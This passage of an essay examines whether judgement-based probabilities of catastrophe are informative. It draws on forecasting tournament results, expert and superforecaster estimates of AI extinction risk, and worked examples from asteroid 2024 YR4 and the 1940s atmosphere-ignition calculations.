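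The other is a very small r, the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes. The decision should rest on the probability that the precaution prevents the catastrophe, which is r times p, where p is the probability of the catastrophe without the precaution. For a government that can halve a 1 in 1,000 risk, that's 1 in 2,000. For a donor whose gift removes a billionth of the same risk, it's 1 in a trillion, and she has to decide whether high stakes can justify acting on so small a probability, the problem known as Pascal's mugging.

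## Whether judgement-based probabilities carry information

The threshold formula is only as useful as the probability that goes into it. When researchers tested judgement-based probabilities on political events, theforecasts did much better than critics would expect, given their suspicion that such a probability reflects little except how worried its author is. Forecasts of human extinction are far harder to test, since nobody could score them afterwards.

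### What a number adds to "unlikely"

In 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. They privately put the probability of success at about 30 per cent, but wrote to him that the plan had "a fair chance of success". David Gray, the general who drafted the report, assumed people would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable and authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Gray came to blame the vague wording for the blunder.

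Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends numerical probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. If a team of engineers says that people are unlikely to land on Mars before 2050, a space agency can't tell whether they mean 5 per cent or 25 per cent, and it might plan differently for each. "Very unlikely" is also too broad, because it covers people reaching Pluto by then as well as reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would require new physics. A set of phrases fine enough to separate all these cases would serve the same purpose as percentages but be easier to misunderstand.

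Alexander answers the usual objection, that a percentage implies more knowledge than anyone has, by arguing that neither probabilities nor plain words show how much evidence is behind them. We answer "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism, and also when asked whether drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of good studies support the first answer, while the second rests on nobody ever having suggested such a thing. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind an answer can ask.

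Alexander mainly argues that there is no good reason to refuse to call good forecasters' estimates probabilities. Suppose Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with an excellent record, puts the probability that Joe Biden will be impeached at 17 per cent. Events to which the team gives 17 per cent happen about 17 per cent of the time, and other good forecasters, working independently, arrive at similar figures. The team raises its estimate when impeachment becomes more likely and lowers it when impeachment becomes less likely, by amounts that most people find reasonable. An oil trader who relied on the estimate would do better in the long run than one who picked a number at random.

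The argument seems right for impeachment, but it depends on how the forecasters perform, which has to be checked for each kind of question. Alexander also mentions a 20 per cent probability that AI will destroy humanity before 2100, and asks readers to treat it exactly the same way, though he agrees that people should hold such estimates more lightly. Nobody has shown that the 20 per cent estimate has any of the properties that make the 17 per cent estimate useful.

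### Forecasting tournaments

The best evidence about political forecasts comes from a series of tournaments that a research agency of the US intelligence community began sponsoring in 2011. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped run one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers. The agency set the questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date or whether China's economy would grow faster than a given rate. The volunteers gave numerical probabilities and could revise them until a question closed.

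The project graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which averages the squared-distance penalty used in the ticket buyer example, so lower is better. Someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers who worked alone and without training averaged 0.189, which is better than always saying 50 per cent, but not by much. Groups with training averaged 0.136. At the end of each year the project picked out the top 2 per cent as "superforecasters", who averaged 0.093. Their forecasts generally remained better than other people's in later years. If they had only been lucky, their scores would have moved back towards the average.

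The project also ran experiments that randomly assigned people to training or to teams. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training, teamwork and tracking, which meant putting the best forecasters together, improved both calibration and resolution. Resolution is the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. It matters because calibration alone is easy to achieve. If 30 per cent of the events in a tournament happen, someone who answers "30 per cent" to every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular event.

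Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts to test whether the numbers carried more information than words would have. They divided the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into equal ranges, moved each forecast to the middle of its range and scored it again. Two ranges correspond roughly to saying only whether something is likely, three to "low", "medium" and "high", and seven to the lists of phrases that intelligence analysts use. The table shows how much worse the scores became on the median question.

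| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Loss with seven ranges | Loss with three ranges | Loss with two ranges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained individuals | 0.162 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 0.100 | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' losses from rounding look enormous partly because their errors were small to begin with. Someone who says 2 per cent about an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0004. If her forecast is rounded into the lower of two ranges, it becomes 25 per cent and her score rises to 0.0625. Still, rounding made even the least skilled group less accurate, so their numbers contained information that vaguer language would have omitted.

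Probability estimates for catastrophes are usually low, and the results for low probabilities are more mixed. When Friedman and colleagues rounded all of the superforecasters' forecasts below about 14 per cent to about 7 per cent, the median score became 32 per cent worse, so superforecasters could tell quite unlikely events from very unlikely ones. When they did the same for all forecasters together, the median score improved by half a per cent. On the typical question, ordinary forecasters' low estimates were no more accurate than giving about 7 per cent every time.

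Alexander goes further and says that even the last digit adds information, so that a superforecaster's 23 per cent is better than 20. That may well be true, but the tournament behind these data was too small to show it. Friedman and colleagues found that the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish 11.3 ranges, each about nine percentage points wide. This estimate is cautious, because they chose the smallest number of ranges at which they could no longer detect a loss of accuracy from rounding, and small losses are very hard to detect. If the right figure is 17 per cent, saying 20 instead makes the expected Brier score worse by only 0.0009. It would take about 1,700 such questions to give the better forecaster a 95 per cent chance of being ahead, and the data set had 380 questions of all kinds.

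The evidence is also limited by how far ahead the volunteers forecast, which was an average of 76 days before a question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results at shorter and longer horizons within the tournament, but they say the data can't establish how well anyone forecasts several years ahead.

### The argument against AI extinction forecasts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think none of this makes forecasts of human extinction reliable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they largely agree with Alexander that giving a probability to a unique event is acceptable in principle, but they object to governments relying on forecasts that AI will wipe out humanity.

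They start from the premise that a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic needs a reference class of past cases similar enough to supply a frequency, a theory that she and the sceptic both accept and from which she can derive the probability, or, failing those, a track record of good judgement. They argue that forecasters of AI extinction have none of these, and conclude that governments, which owe the public a justification for costly policies, shouldn't act on the forecasts.

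A car insurer has good reference classes, such as drivers in the same city or of the same age, and its estimates might differ by 20 per cent or so depending on which it chooses. Reference classes for political events are harder to find, but Tetlock argues that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no exact precedent, belonged to broader classes such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of one.

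Narayanan and Kapoor use a Sherlock Holmes story to illustrate how a theory can justify a precise probability. Holmes says he has a two-thirds chance of catching a thief. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, so the only uncertainty is which bust holds it. Scientists can similarly estimate the risk of asteroid impacts using physics and evidence from thousands of small impacts. For AI, forecasters have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this estimate much shakier than those about asteroids, and they point out that it would not show whether people could control the system.

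The remaining possible reason to trust such a probability is the forecaster's track record. Suppose someone who has called many elections correctly announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because her success with elections doesn't show that she can predict alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about superforecasters who give a probability that AI will cause human extinction.

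The argument about reference classes is weakest where it moves from having no good class to having no basis at all for a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the suitability of a reference class is a matter of degree. A poor class can still exclude some answers. As Alexander says, most technologies don't destroy the world, which is a reason to start with a low probability, but AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. Such considerations count against 90 per cent, and perhaps against 1 in a billion, though they can't distinguish 1 per cent from 3 per cent. The argument about track records is stronger, and the largest attempt to forecast human extinction gives some evidence on it.

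### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit group that studies forecasting, held this tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts would bring knowledge, the superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and with prizes for accuracy the two groups were expected to converge on good forecasts.

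The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for distant events they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This method, called reciprocal scoring, assumes that careful work brings people closer to the truth, and that seeking the truth is therefore the best way to predict what other careful people will say. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it produced good forecasts in some earlier tests, such as predictions about the effects of Covid-19 policies. They doubt that it works when there is little evidence to find, since people could then do just as well by guessing a widely known number. The medians from 2022 are now known widely enough for participants to use them in this way.

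According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the probability of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and of human extinction at 6 per cent. The median superforecaster put them at 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 3 per cent, but a quarter of them gave 0.25 per cent or less and a quarter gave 12 per cent or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and three-quarters of them gave 1 per cent or less.

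Narayanan and Kapoor stress the widest gap available, a factor of at least 100 between the upper quartile of the experts and the lower quartile of the superforecasters. The medians, 3 per cent for the experts and 0.38 per cent for the superforecasters, differ by a factor of eight. That difference matters for a precaution whose action threshold lies between the two medians, but not for the billion-dollar precaution discussed earlier, because both medians are well above its threshold of 1 in 5,000.

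Defenders of these numbers should worry more about a finding that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*: after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views, although the organisers paid people to share their best arguments. They remark that this would be puzzling if the participants had been updating on evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. It makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. Samotsvety's 17 per cent looked like a probability partly because of independent agreement, but these participants did not agree even after months of discussion.

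The groups were also unrepresentative. About 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. One commenter on the announcement noted that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor also read participants' reasons for their forecasts and found mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

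A related survey shows that a probability can carry little information when the person giving it has no settled view. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5 per cent. In a follow-up, it gave respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median became 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, people's tendency to guess close to a number they have just seen or have in mind. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for the experts, who mostly had views already, and for the superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That's plausible, but the tournament didn't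 test it.

### The questions that have resolved

The tournament also included short-term questions, and by mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate when experts were scored only on questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance.

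Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute looked at four measures. Three were standard tests for language models, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3 per cent, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. Across all four outcomes, the superforecasters' average probability was 9.7 per cent and the experts' was 24.6 per cent.

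These results are only limited evidence that the experts were also right about extinction. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these likelihood ratios would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, since they all resulted from faster progress in language models. The true ratio is probably closer to 3 or 4 to 1. That ratio also concerns how fast AI improves, and a person can be quite wrong about that but right that a very capable AI wouldn't kill everyone.

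On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress, and the experts did worse. The experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So the AI questions don't show that specialists are generally better forecasters.

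Individual participants did no better than an algorithm that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because some of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly. Participants did far outperform a sample of the educated public. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the algorithm that extended the current trend.

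The most important result for extinction is that the institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks. It had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. Karger and colleagues report that the people most concerned about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which helps explain the result. If the two sides expect much the same things in the short run, we can't use short-run events to judge which side is right.

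The 38 questions resolved so far are a small sample, and many share outcomes, so a weak relation between accuracy and worry could easily have gone undetected. More questions will resolve in 2030, and some may distinguish the groups better.

### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, in practice, we could not use a track record to detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, have a large supply of events to forecast, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G does the same, except that she reports 1 per cent for anything less likely, even a 1-in-a-million event. How many events must each of them forecast for F to have a 95 per cent chance of the better score?

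They calculate that it takes on the order of a trillion with the Brier score and 100 million with the logarithmic score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. They conclude that nobody could ever detect the exaggeration.

These huge numbers depend on F and G forecasting different events, so that F's tiny advantage gets lost in the luck of which events each of them drew. (The figure of 100 million leaves out constant factors, which raise it to about 2 billion.) In the intelligence agency's tournaments, by contrast, participants forecast the same events, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes. When F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, because they give identical answers to the 99 per cent of questions whose true probability is above 1 per cent and so receive identical scores on them.

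Only the other questions can separate them. Write e for G's floor of 0.01, and write the true probability of one of these events as p = xe, where x lies between 0 and 1. If the event happens, F's logarithmic score minus G's is ln x, which is negative because F thought the event less likely. If it doesn't happen, F gains about e(1 − x). F's expected lead on the question is therefore about

e(x ln x + 1 − x).

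Over all values of x from 0 to 1, x ln x averages −1/4 and 1 − x averages 1/2, so the mean lead is e/4, or 0.0025. The variance comes almost entirely from the rare occasions when one of these events happens. This variance is about the average of e·x(ln x)², which is also e/4, so the standard deviation is about 0.05.

After n such questions, F's expected lead is 0.0025n, with a standard deviation of 0.05√n. F has a 95 per cent chance of being ahead when the expected lead reaches about 1.64 standard deviations, after roughly 1,000 questions. This figure is rough because only about five of the 1,000 events would occur. If the questions cover the whole range of probabilities, only one in a hundred is useful, and the total rises to about 100,000. The Brier score also needs about 100,000 questions instead of a trillion.

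An organiser who deliberately asked about rare events could expose an exaggerator with a large but not absurd number of questions. Gross exaggeration is even easier to catch, and catching it doesn't require comparison with a perfect forecaster. Suppose someone gives a probability of 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events, and the true probability of each is 1 in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1 per cent were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5 per cent. But a few hundred questions would not be enough to show whether a forecaster who says 1 in 100,000 is more accurate than one who says 1 in a million.

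A tournament can test small probabilities by asking about hundreds of rare bankruptcies or floods, but it can't test forecasts of human extinction this way because humanity has only one future. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Survival to 2100 would only slightly favour the superforecasters' median forecast, which implies a 99.62 per cent chance of survival, over the AI experts', which implies 97 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, so someone who thought the two forecasts equally credible in 2022 would, if humanity survived, end the century 50.7 per cent confident in the superforecasters' forecast.

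### Bias in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasts of AI extinction are probably too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe that AI will change the world, and they then work among others who believe it. In the AI safety community, they say, a high estimate has become a way to signal commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with the effective altruism community, so people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. These are reasonable suspicions, and the make-up of the tournament's expert group gives them some support.

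Their argument about incentives is less convincing. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will rationally report the top of her range. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, her expected score is best when she reports the mean. If she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 1 in 10,000, she should report about 1 per cent. That may look alarmist to someone who expected the geometric mean, about 0.14 per cent. But she should also use 1 per cent in the threshold formula, because a precaution against a risk that has an even chance of being 2 per cent is worth at least half as much as one against a risk known to be 2 per cent.

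The larger problem is that Narayanan and Kapoor consider only upward bias. In another footnote they say that they find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive and leave them out because people who want to restrict others' freedom must bear the burden of proof. That may be the right rule for deciding who has to justify a policy, but it can't show whether an estimate is too high. If estimates are biased in both directions, correcting only the upward bias will leave them too low.

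Biases may also push probabilities down. titotal mentions normalcy bias (the tendency to expect the future to resemble the present) and the wish to avoid frightening information. Forecasting tournaments may strengthen normalcy bias. The success of the no-change algorithm suggests that "nothing much will change" is usually an excellent forecast over a few months, and a person who has learned to rely on it might do so too much when asked about the next 75 years. The superforecasters' low probabilities for AI progress are consistent with this.

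Treating "unknowable" as "low" would also be a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the risk is high. The commenter also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase the danger, and asked how they could be so confident when the forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend that expectation in a later essay. Any defence of it will need some judgement about which policies make extinction more likely.

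It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overestimate a risk because one knows little about it. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the probability that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 per cent sure of anything, so he says 5 per cent. Geologists' best estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer about 700 times too high. His attempt at humility relied on an unstated rule that anything he knows little about has at least a 1 in 20 chance of happening. Unreliable forecasts don't justify adopting that rule or assuming that the danger is negligible.

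### What a track record can transfer

Some forecasting skill clearly carries over from one subject to another. When Friedman and colleagues sorted the Good Judgment Project's questions into eleven regions and fifteen topics, the categories did little to predict how finely people could judge probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters matched specialists on the specialists' own subjects over two or three years. A good record is therefore a decent reason to expect a forecaster to start from sensible base rates, revise her estimates when news arrives and avoid overconfidence. If she gives a new kind of event a 30 per cent chance of happening by next summer, her estimate deserves more trust than a stranger's estimate of 70 per cent.

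The forecasting record provides much less support for a probability when the event is rare, distant and unlike anything the forecaster has predicted before. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede that tournaments are "misaligned" with the aim of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The concession carries some weight because Tetlock's own work did much to show what tournaments can achieve.

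An estimate of extinction risk usually combines several judgements, and a track record can support some of them without supporting the rest. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent probability that someone will build an AI more capable than any human by 2100, and a 2 per cent probability that such an AI would then kill everyone, so that the probability of both is 1.2 per cent. She can earn at least some trust in the 60 per cent by forecasting AI progress over the next few years, and the results so far suggest that many people's figures of this sort were too low. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of this kind, as long as the questions concern real economic and social effects, since high exam scores are weak evidence of what AI will do in the world.

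Nothing in her record supports the 2 per cent. Raising it to 20 per cent would make her estimate of extinction ten times higher without changing her score on any resolved question. To defend the 2 per cent, she would have to explain how such an AI might kill everyone and what might stop it, in enough detail for other people to check.

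## Grounding a probability in mechanisms and physical laws

The easiest credence to defend is one that matches a known chance, as David Lewis's Principal Principle requires. The principle also implies that someone unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by her credence in it. Suppose a technician thinks a radium atom is equally likely to be radium-226, which has a half-life of 1,600 years, or radium-228, which has a half-life of 5.75 years. Over the next 5.75 years, a radium-226 atom has a 0.25 per cent chance of decaying and a radium-228 atom has a 50 per cent chance. Her credence that the atom will decay should therefore be about 25 per cent, even though neither isotope's chance is close to that.

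Nobody can look up the objective chance of a nuclear war or of an ice sheet collapsing, and for some hazards that chance wouldn't be much use. An asteroid's position and velocity today almost completely determine where it will be in ten years, so its chance of hitting the Earth then is already very close to 0 or 1. Astronomers who put the probability at 3 per cent are describing how much they know about the orbit. A credence like theirs has to come from understanding how the catastrophe would happen.

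### What a mechanism adds

In January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets warned against launching Challenger. They had little evidence beyond a physical mechanism. Rubber seals kept hot gas inside the boosters' joints, and the engineers argued that cold would stiffen the rubber, that a stiff seal would be slow to close the gap in a joint, and that gas escaping through the gap could destroy the shuttle. The seals had never flown colder than about 12°C, and the forecast for the launch was below freezing. Earlier flights were therefore weak evidence about this one, but the engineers could use the mechanism to reason about what might happen at the lower temperature.

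The mechanism also let people split one unanswerable question, whether the shuttle would explode, into smaller ones they could test separately. They could test whether cold stiffens the rubber, for example, without a rocket. The physicist Richard Feynman did so at a public hearing after the accident, with a clamp and a glass of iced water.

Physical laws can also rule out some outcomes. An asteroid 60 metres across can wreck a city, but it doesn't carry enough energy to end civilisation, whatever its orbit.

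*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, uses Challenger to answer people who think that estimates of the danger from AI are uniquely subjective. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to derive rough, contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements. The essay concludes that estimates of AI risk differ only in degree. That's true, but the degree matters a lot, because anyone could test the O-ring rubber by chilling it, and it's much less clear how to test some of the steps by which AI might cause a catastrophe.

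To get a probability from a mechanism, we also need to know how often its causes occur or how strong they are. Asteroids are a good example, because astronomers can estimate the danger both from the general rate of impacts and from the orbits of individual objects.

### How often large asteroids hit

Nobody has a record of many large impacts, but small ones happen all the time. In 2002 the astronomer Peter Brown and colleagues analysed about 300 explosions in the atmosphere that American satellites had detected over eight and a half years. They found that the number of impacts per year with an energy of at least E kilotons of TNT is roughly

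3.7 × E^(−0.9).

This gives between three and four impacts of at least 1 kiloton each year, and about one every 1,100 years of at least 10 megatons, roughly the energy of the object that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908.

Extending the formula this far is reasonable because most asteroids, small and large, are fragments of the same sort of collisions, which produce many more small pieces than big ones. But one formula may not fit every size. For an asteroid a kilometre across, with an energy of about 100,000 megatons, it gives one impact in 4 million years. Astronomers can check this by counting asteroids. There are nearly a thousand of that size or larger near the Earth's orbit, and each has an average chance of about 2 in a billion of hitting the Earth in a given year. That makes one impact in about 500,000 years, so the formula's estimate of the impact rate was too low by a factor of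 eight.

Astronomers can then use orbits instead of the average rate. They have found roughly 95 per cent of these kilometre-sized asteroids, and none of them is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Most of the remaining danger comes from the undiscovered 5 per cent, so the annual probability falls from 1 in 500,000 to about 1 in 10 million. The long-run rate hasn't changed, but the orbits are more direct evidence about the next century.

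### The case of 2024 YR4

To calculate the probability that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers need what Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call a theory, a model and a calculation. The theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model consists of the positions, velocities and masses of the asteroid and the bodies that pull on it. Telescopes measure positions with small errors, so many slightly different orbits fit the observations. For the calculation, astronomers run these orbits forward and find the share that hit the Earth, giving more weight to those that fit better.

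A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three main monitoring centres identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032 as soon as the discovery was announced. By 27 January the probability had passed 1 per cent, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), a study that searched old images for the asteroid. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives the later figures. The probability reached 2.3 per cent and then, on 18 February, 3.1 per cent, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5 per cent the next day, 0.28 per cent a day later, and 0.004 per cent by the end of the month.

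In the European Space Agency's own calculations, the probability peaked at 2.8 per cent, then fell to 1.4, 0.16 and, on 25 February, 0.001 per cent (ESA, 2025).

As the danger to the Earth disappeared, the probability that the asteroid would hit the Moon rose from 0.8 per cent to 4.3 per cent, where it stayed until the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) calculated in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* that it will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800. In September, Farnocchia (2026) put its diameter at about 61 metres in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* and repeated that it can't hit the Earth or the Moon for at least a hundred years.

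The probability of an impact tripled in three weeks, even though the asteroid was going to miss all along, because the range of its possible paths narrowed while still including the Earth. Scientific American compared the asteroid to a bullet and the Earth to the bull's-eye of a paper target. The bull's-eye takes up little of the possible area if the bullet could land anywhere on the paper, but much more once we know that it will land near the middle. The probability keeps growing until the possible area no longer includes the bull's-eye.

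A simplified calculation shows how sharp the reversal is. Suppose astronomers' best estimate is that an asteroid will miss the Earth's centre by a distance d, with errors that follow a bell curve of standard deviation σ. If the Earth has width W, the probability of a hit is approximately

W / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−d² / 2σ²).

Better measurements reduce σ. This makes the curve taller, which raises the probability, but it also puts the Earth further out in the tail, which lowers it. The probability peaks when σ equals d. The table uses d = 100,000 kilometres and W = 12,756 kilometres, the Earth's diameter, and leaves out the Earth's gravity.

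| Standard deviation of the predicted position | Probability of impact |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 km | 0.5% |
| 300,000 km | 1.6% |
| 100,000 km | 3.1% |
| 50,000 km | 1.4% |
| 30,000 km | 0.07% |
| 20,000 km | 0.0001% |

While the figure was still climbing, ESA told the public that a rising probability was "an expected result". This is true of an asteroid that will pass fairly close, but it can't be true on average. A coherent forecaster's probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold after the next observation, so if astronomers expected tomorrow's figure to be higher on average than today's, they should raise today's. If 100 asteroids each have a 1 per cent probability of impact, at most about 32 of them should ever reach 3.1 per cent, and one of those should hit. The rest should fall towards zero.

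The 3.1 per cent was a good estimate, even though the asteroid will miss. NASA (2026) explained that the later figures differed because astronomers knew more about where the asteroid would be, not because its path had changed. Nobody could check the estimate against a track record, since only one other dangerous asteroid, Apophis in 2004, has come close to 3 per cent. But astronomers can check the orbit, and forecasters of human extinction have no comparable check. When the Webb telescope found 2024 YR4 again, it was half a standard deviation from the position predicted from the earlier orbit.

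Others can also repeat the calculation. De Wit and colleagues give the asteroid's predicted position in 2032 along a line through the target area. The 2025 orbit put it at −269,000 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 23,000. The asteroid would hit the Moon if it passed between −260,500 and −257,870. The share of a bell curve between those two points is 4.2 per cent, almost exactly NASA's figure. The 2026 orbit moved the prediction to −280,610 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 720, so the Moon is about 28 standard deviations from the predicted position.

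The astronomers still had to use some judgement, mostly about which evidence was good enough to include. Micheli and colleagues describe photographs from 2016 that covered the place where the asteroid would have been if it were on course to hit the Earth. Nobody could see it there, but it would have been so faint that the photographs might well have missed it. The astronomers therefore didn't count its absence as evidence against an impact.

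International groups responded before they knew whether the asteroid would hit Earth. They had agreed in advance to coordinate observations of any asteroid over 10 metres across with an impact probability above 1 per cent, and to consider further action if it was over 50 metres. On 3 February the group responsible for planning space missions decided to keep observing the asteroid before doing more. That was sensible because the possible impact was almost eight years away and new observations were arriving almost every night.

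### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues in Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If the bomb heated the air enough to start this reaction, and the reaction then heated the air around it, the explosion might spread across the planet. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, recalled working through the problem and finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

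Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a detailed version at Los Alamos in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the rate at which hot air would gain energy from fusion with the rate at which it would lose energy as its electrons gave off radiation. This radiation escapes easily because air is transparent. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

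Physicists understood the loss well, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other. The three authors therefore chose to exaggerate the danger. They assumed that the nuclei would react whenever they came into contact, which gave each nucleus a target area of about 2 barns (a barn is a tiny unit of area used in nuclear physics). The closest available measurements, of neutrons striking nitrogen, had never exceeded about an eighth of a barn, so the assumed value was about 16 times the highest one measured.

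Even then, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain, called the safety factor, fell with rising temperature to a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. This figure is a margin above the break-even value of 1, not a probability, and it applies only if the nuclei react about as readily as they possibly could.

No bomb could have produced such temperatures in the air anyway. It would have to heat a ball of air estimated at more than 100 metres across, because particles from the reaction would escape from a smaller one. By a rough calculation, heating just the nuclei in that ball to 100 billion degrees would take about a million times the energy of the first atomic bomb. In a ball that large, the electrons would also lose more energy by colliding with the radiation as it escaped.

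The report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but it couldn't rule out a more complicated form of burning. It recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Teller had told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that he thought the risk had been greater at the first test, when physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts.

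Bethe (1946) reached the same conclusion for the public by a simpler route. A bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, whereas the centre of the sun is at about 20 million. Even there, the most important reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel, which is slower than an explosion by a factor of at least 10^14. Bethe also argued that the extrapolation was safe because the particles would have less energy than those physicists already studied in the laboratory, and the theory for low energies had always passed its tests. He treated the stars only as supplementary evidence, since our knowledge of their temperatures is partly theoretical. He also wanted a new calculation before anyone tested an improved bomb.

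In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, who had supervised part of the bomb project. According to Buck, Compton said he had approved the test after calculating that the odds of a runaway reaction were "slightly less" than one in three million. Bethe replied in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere.

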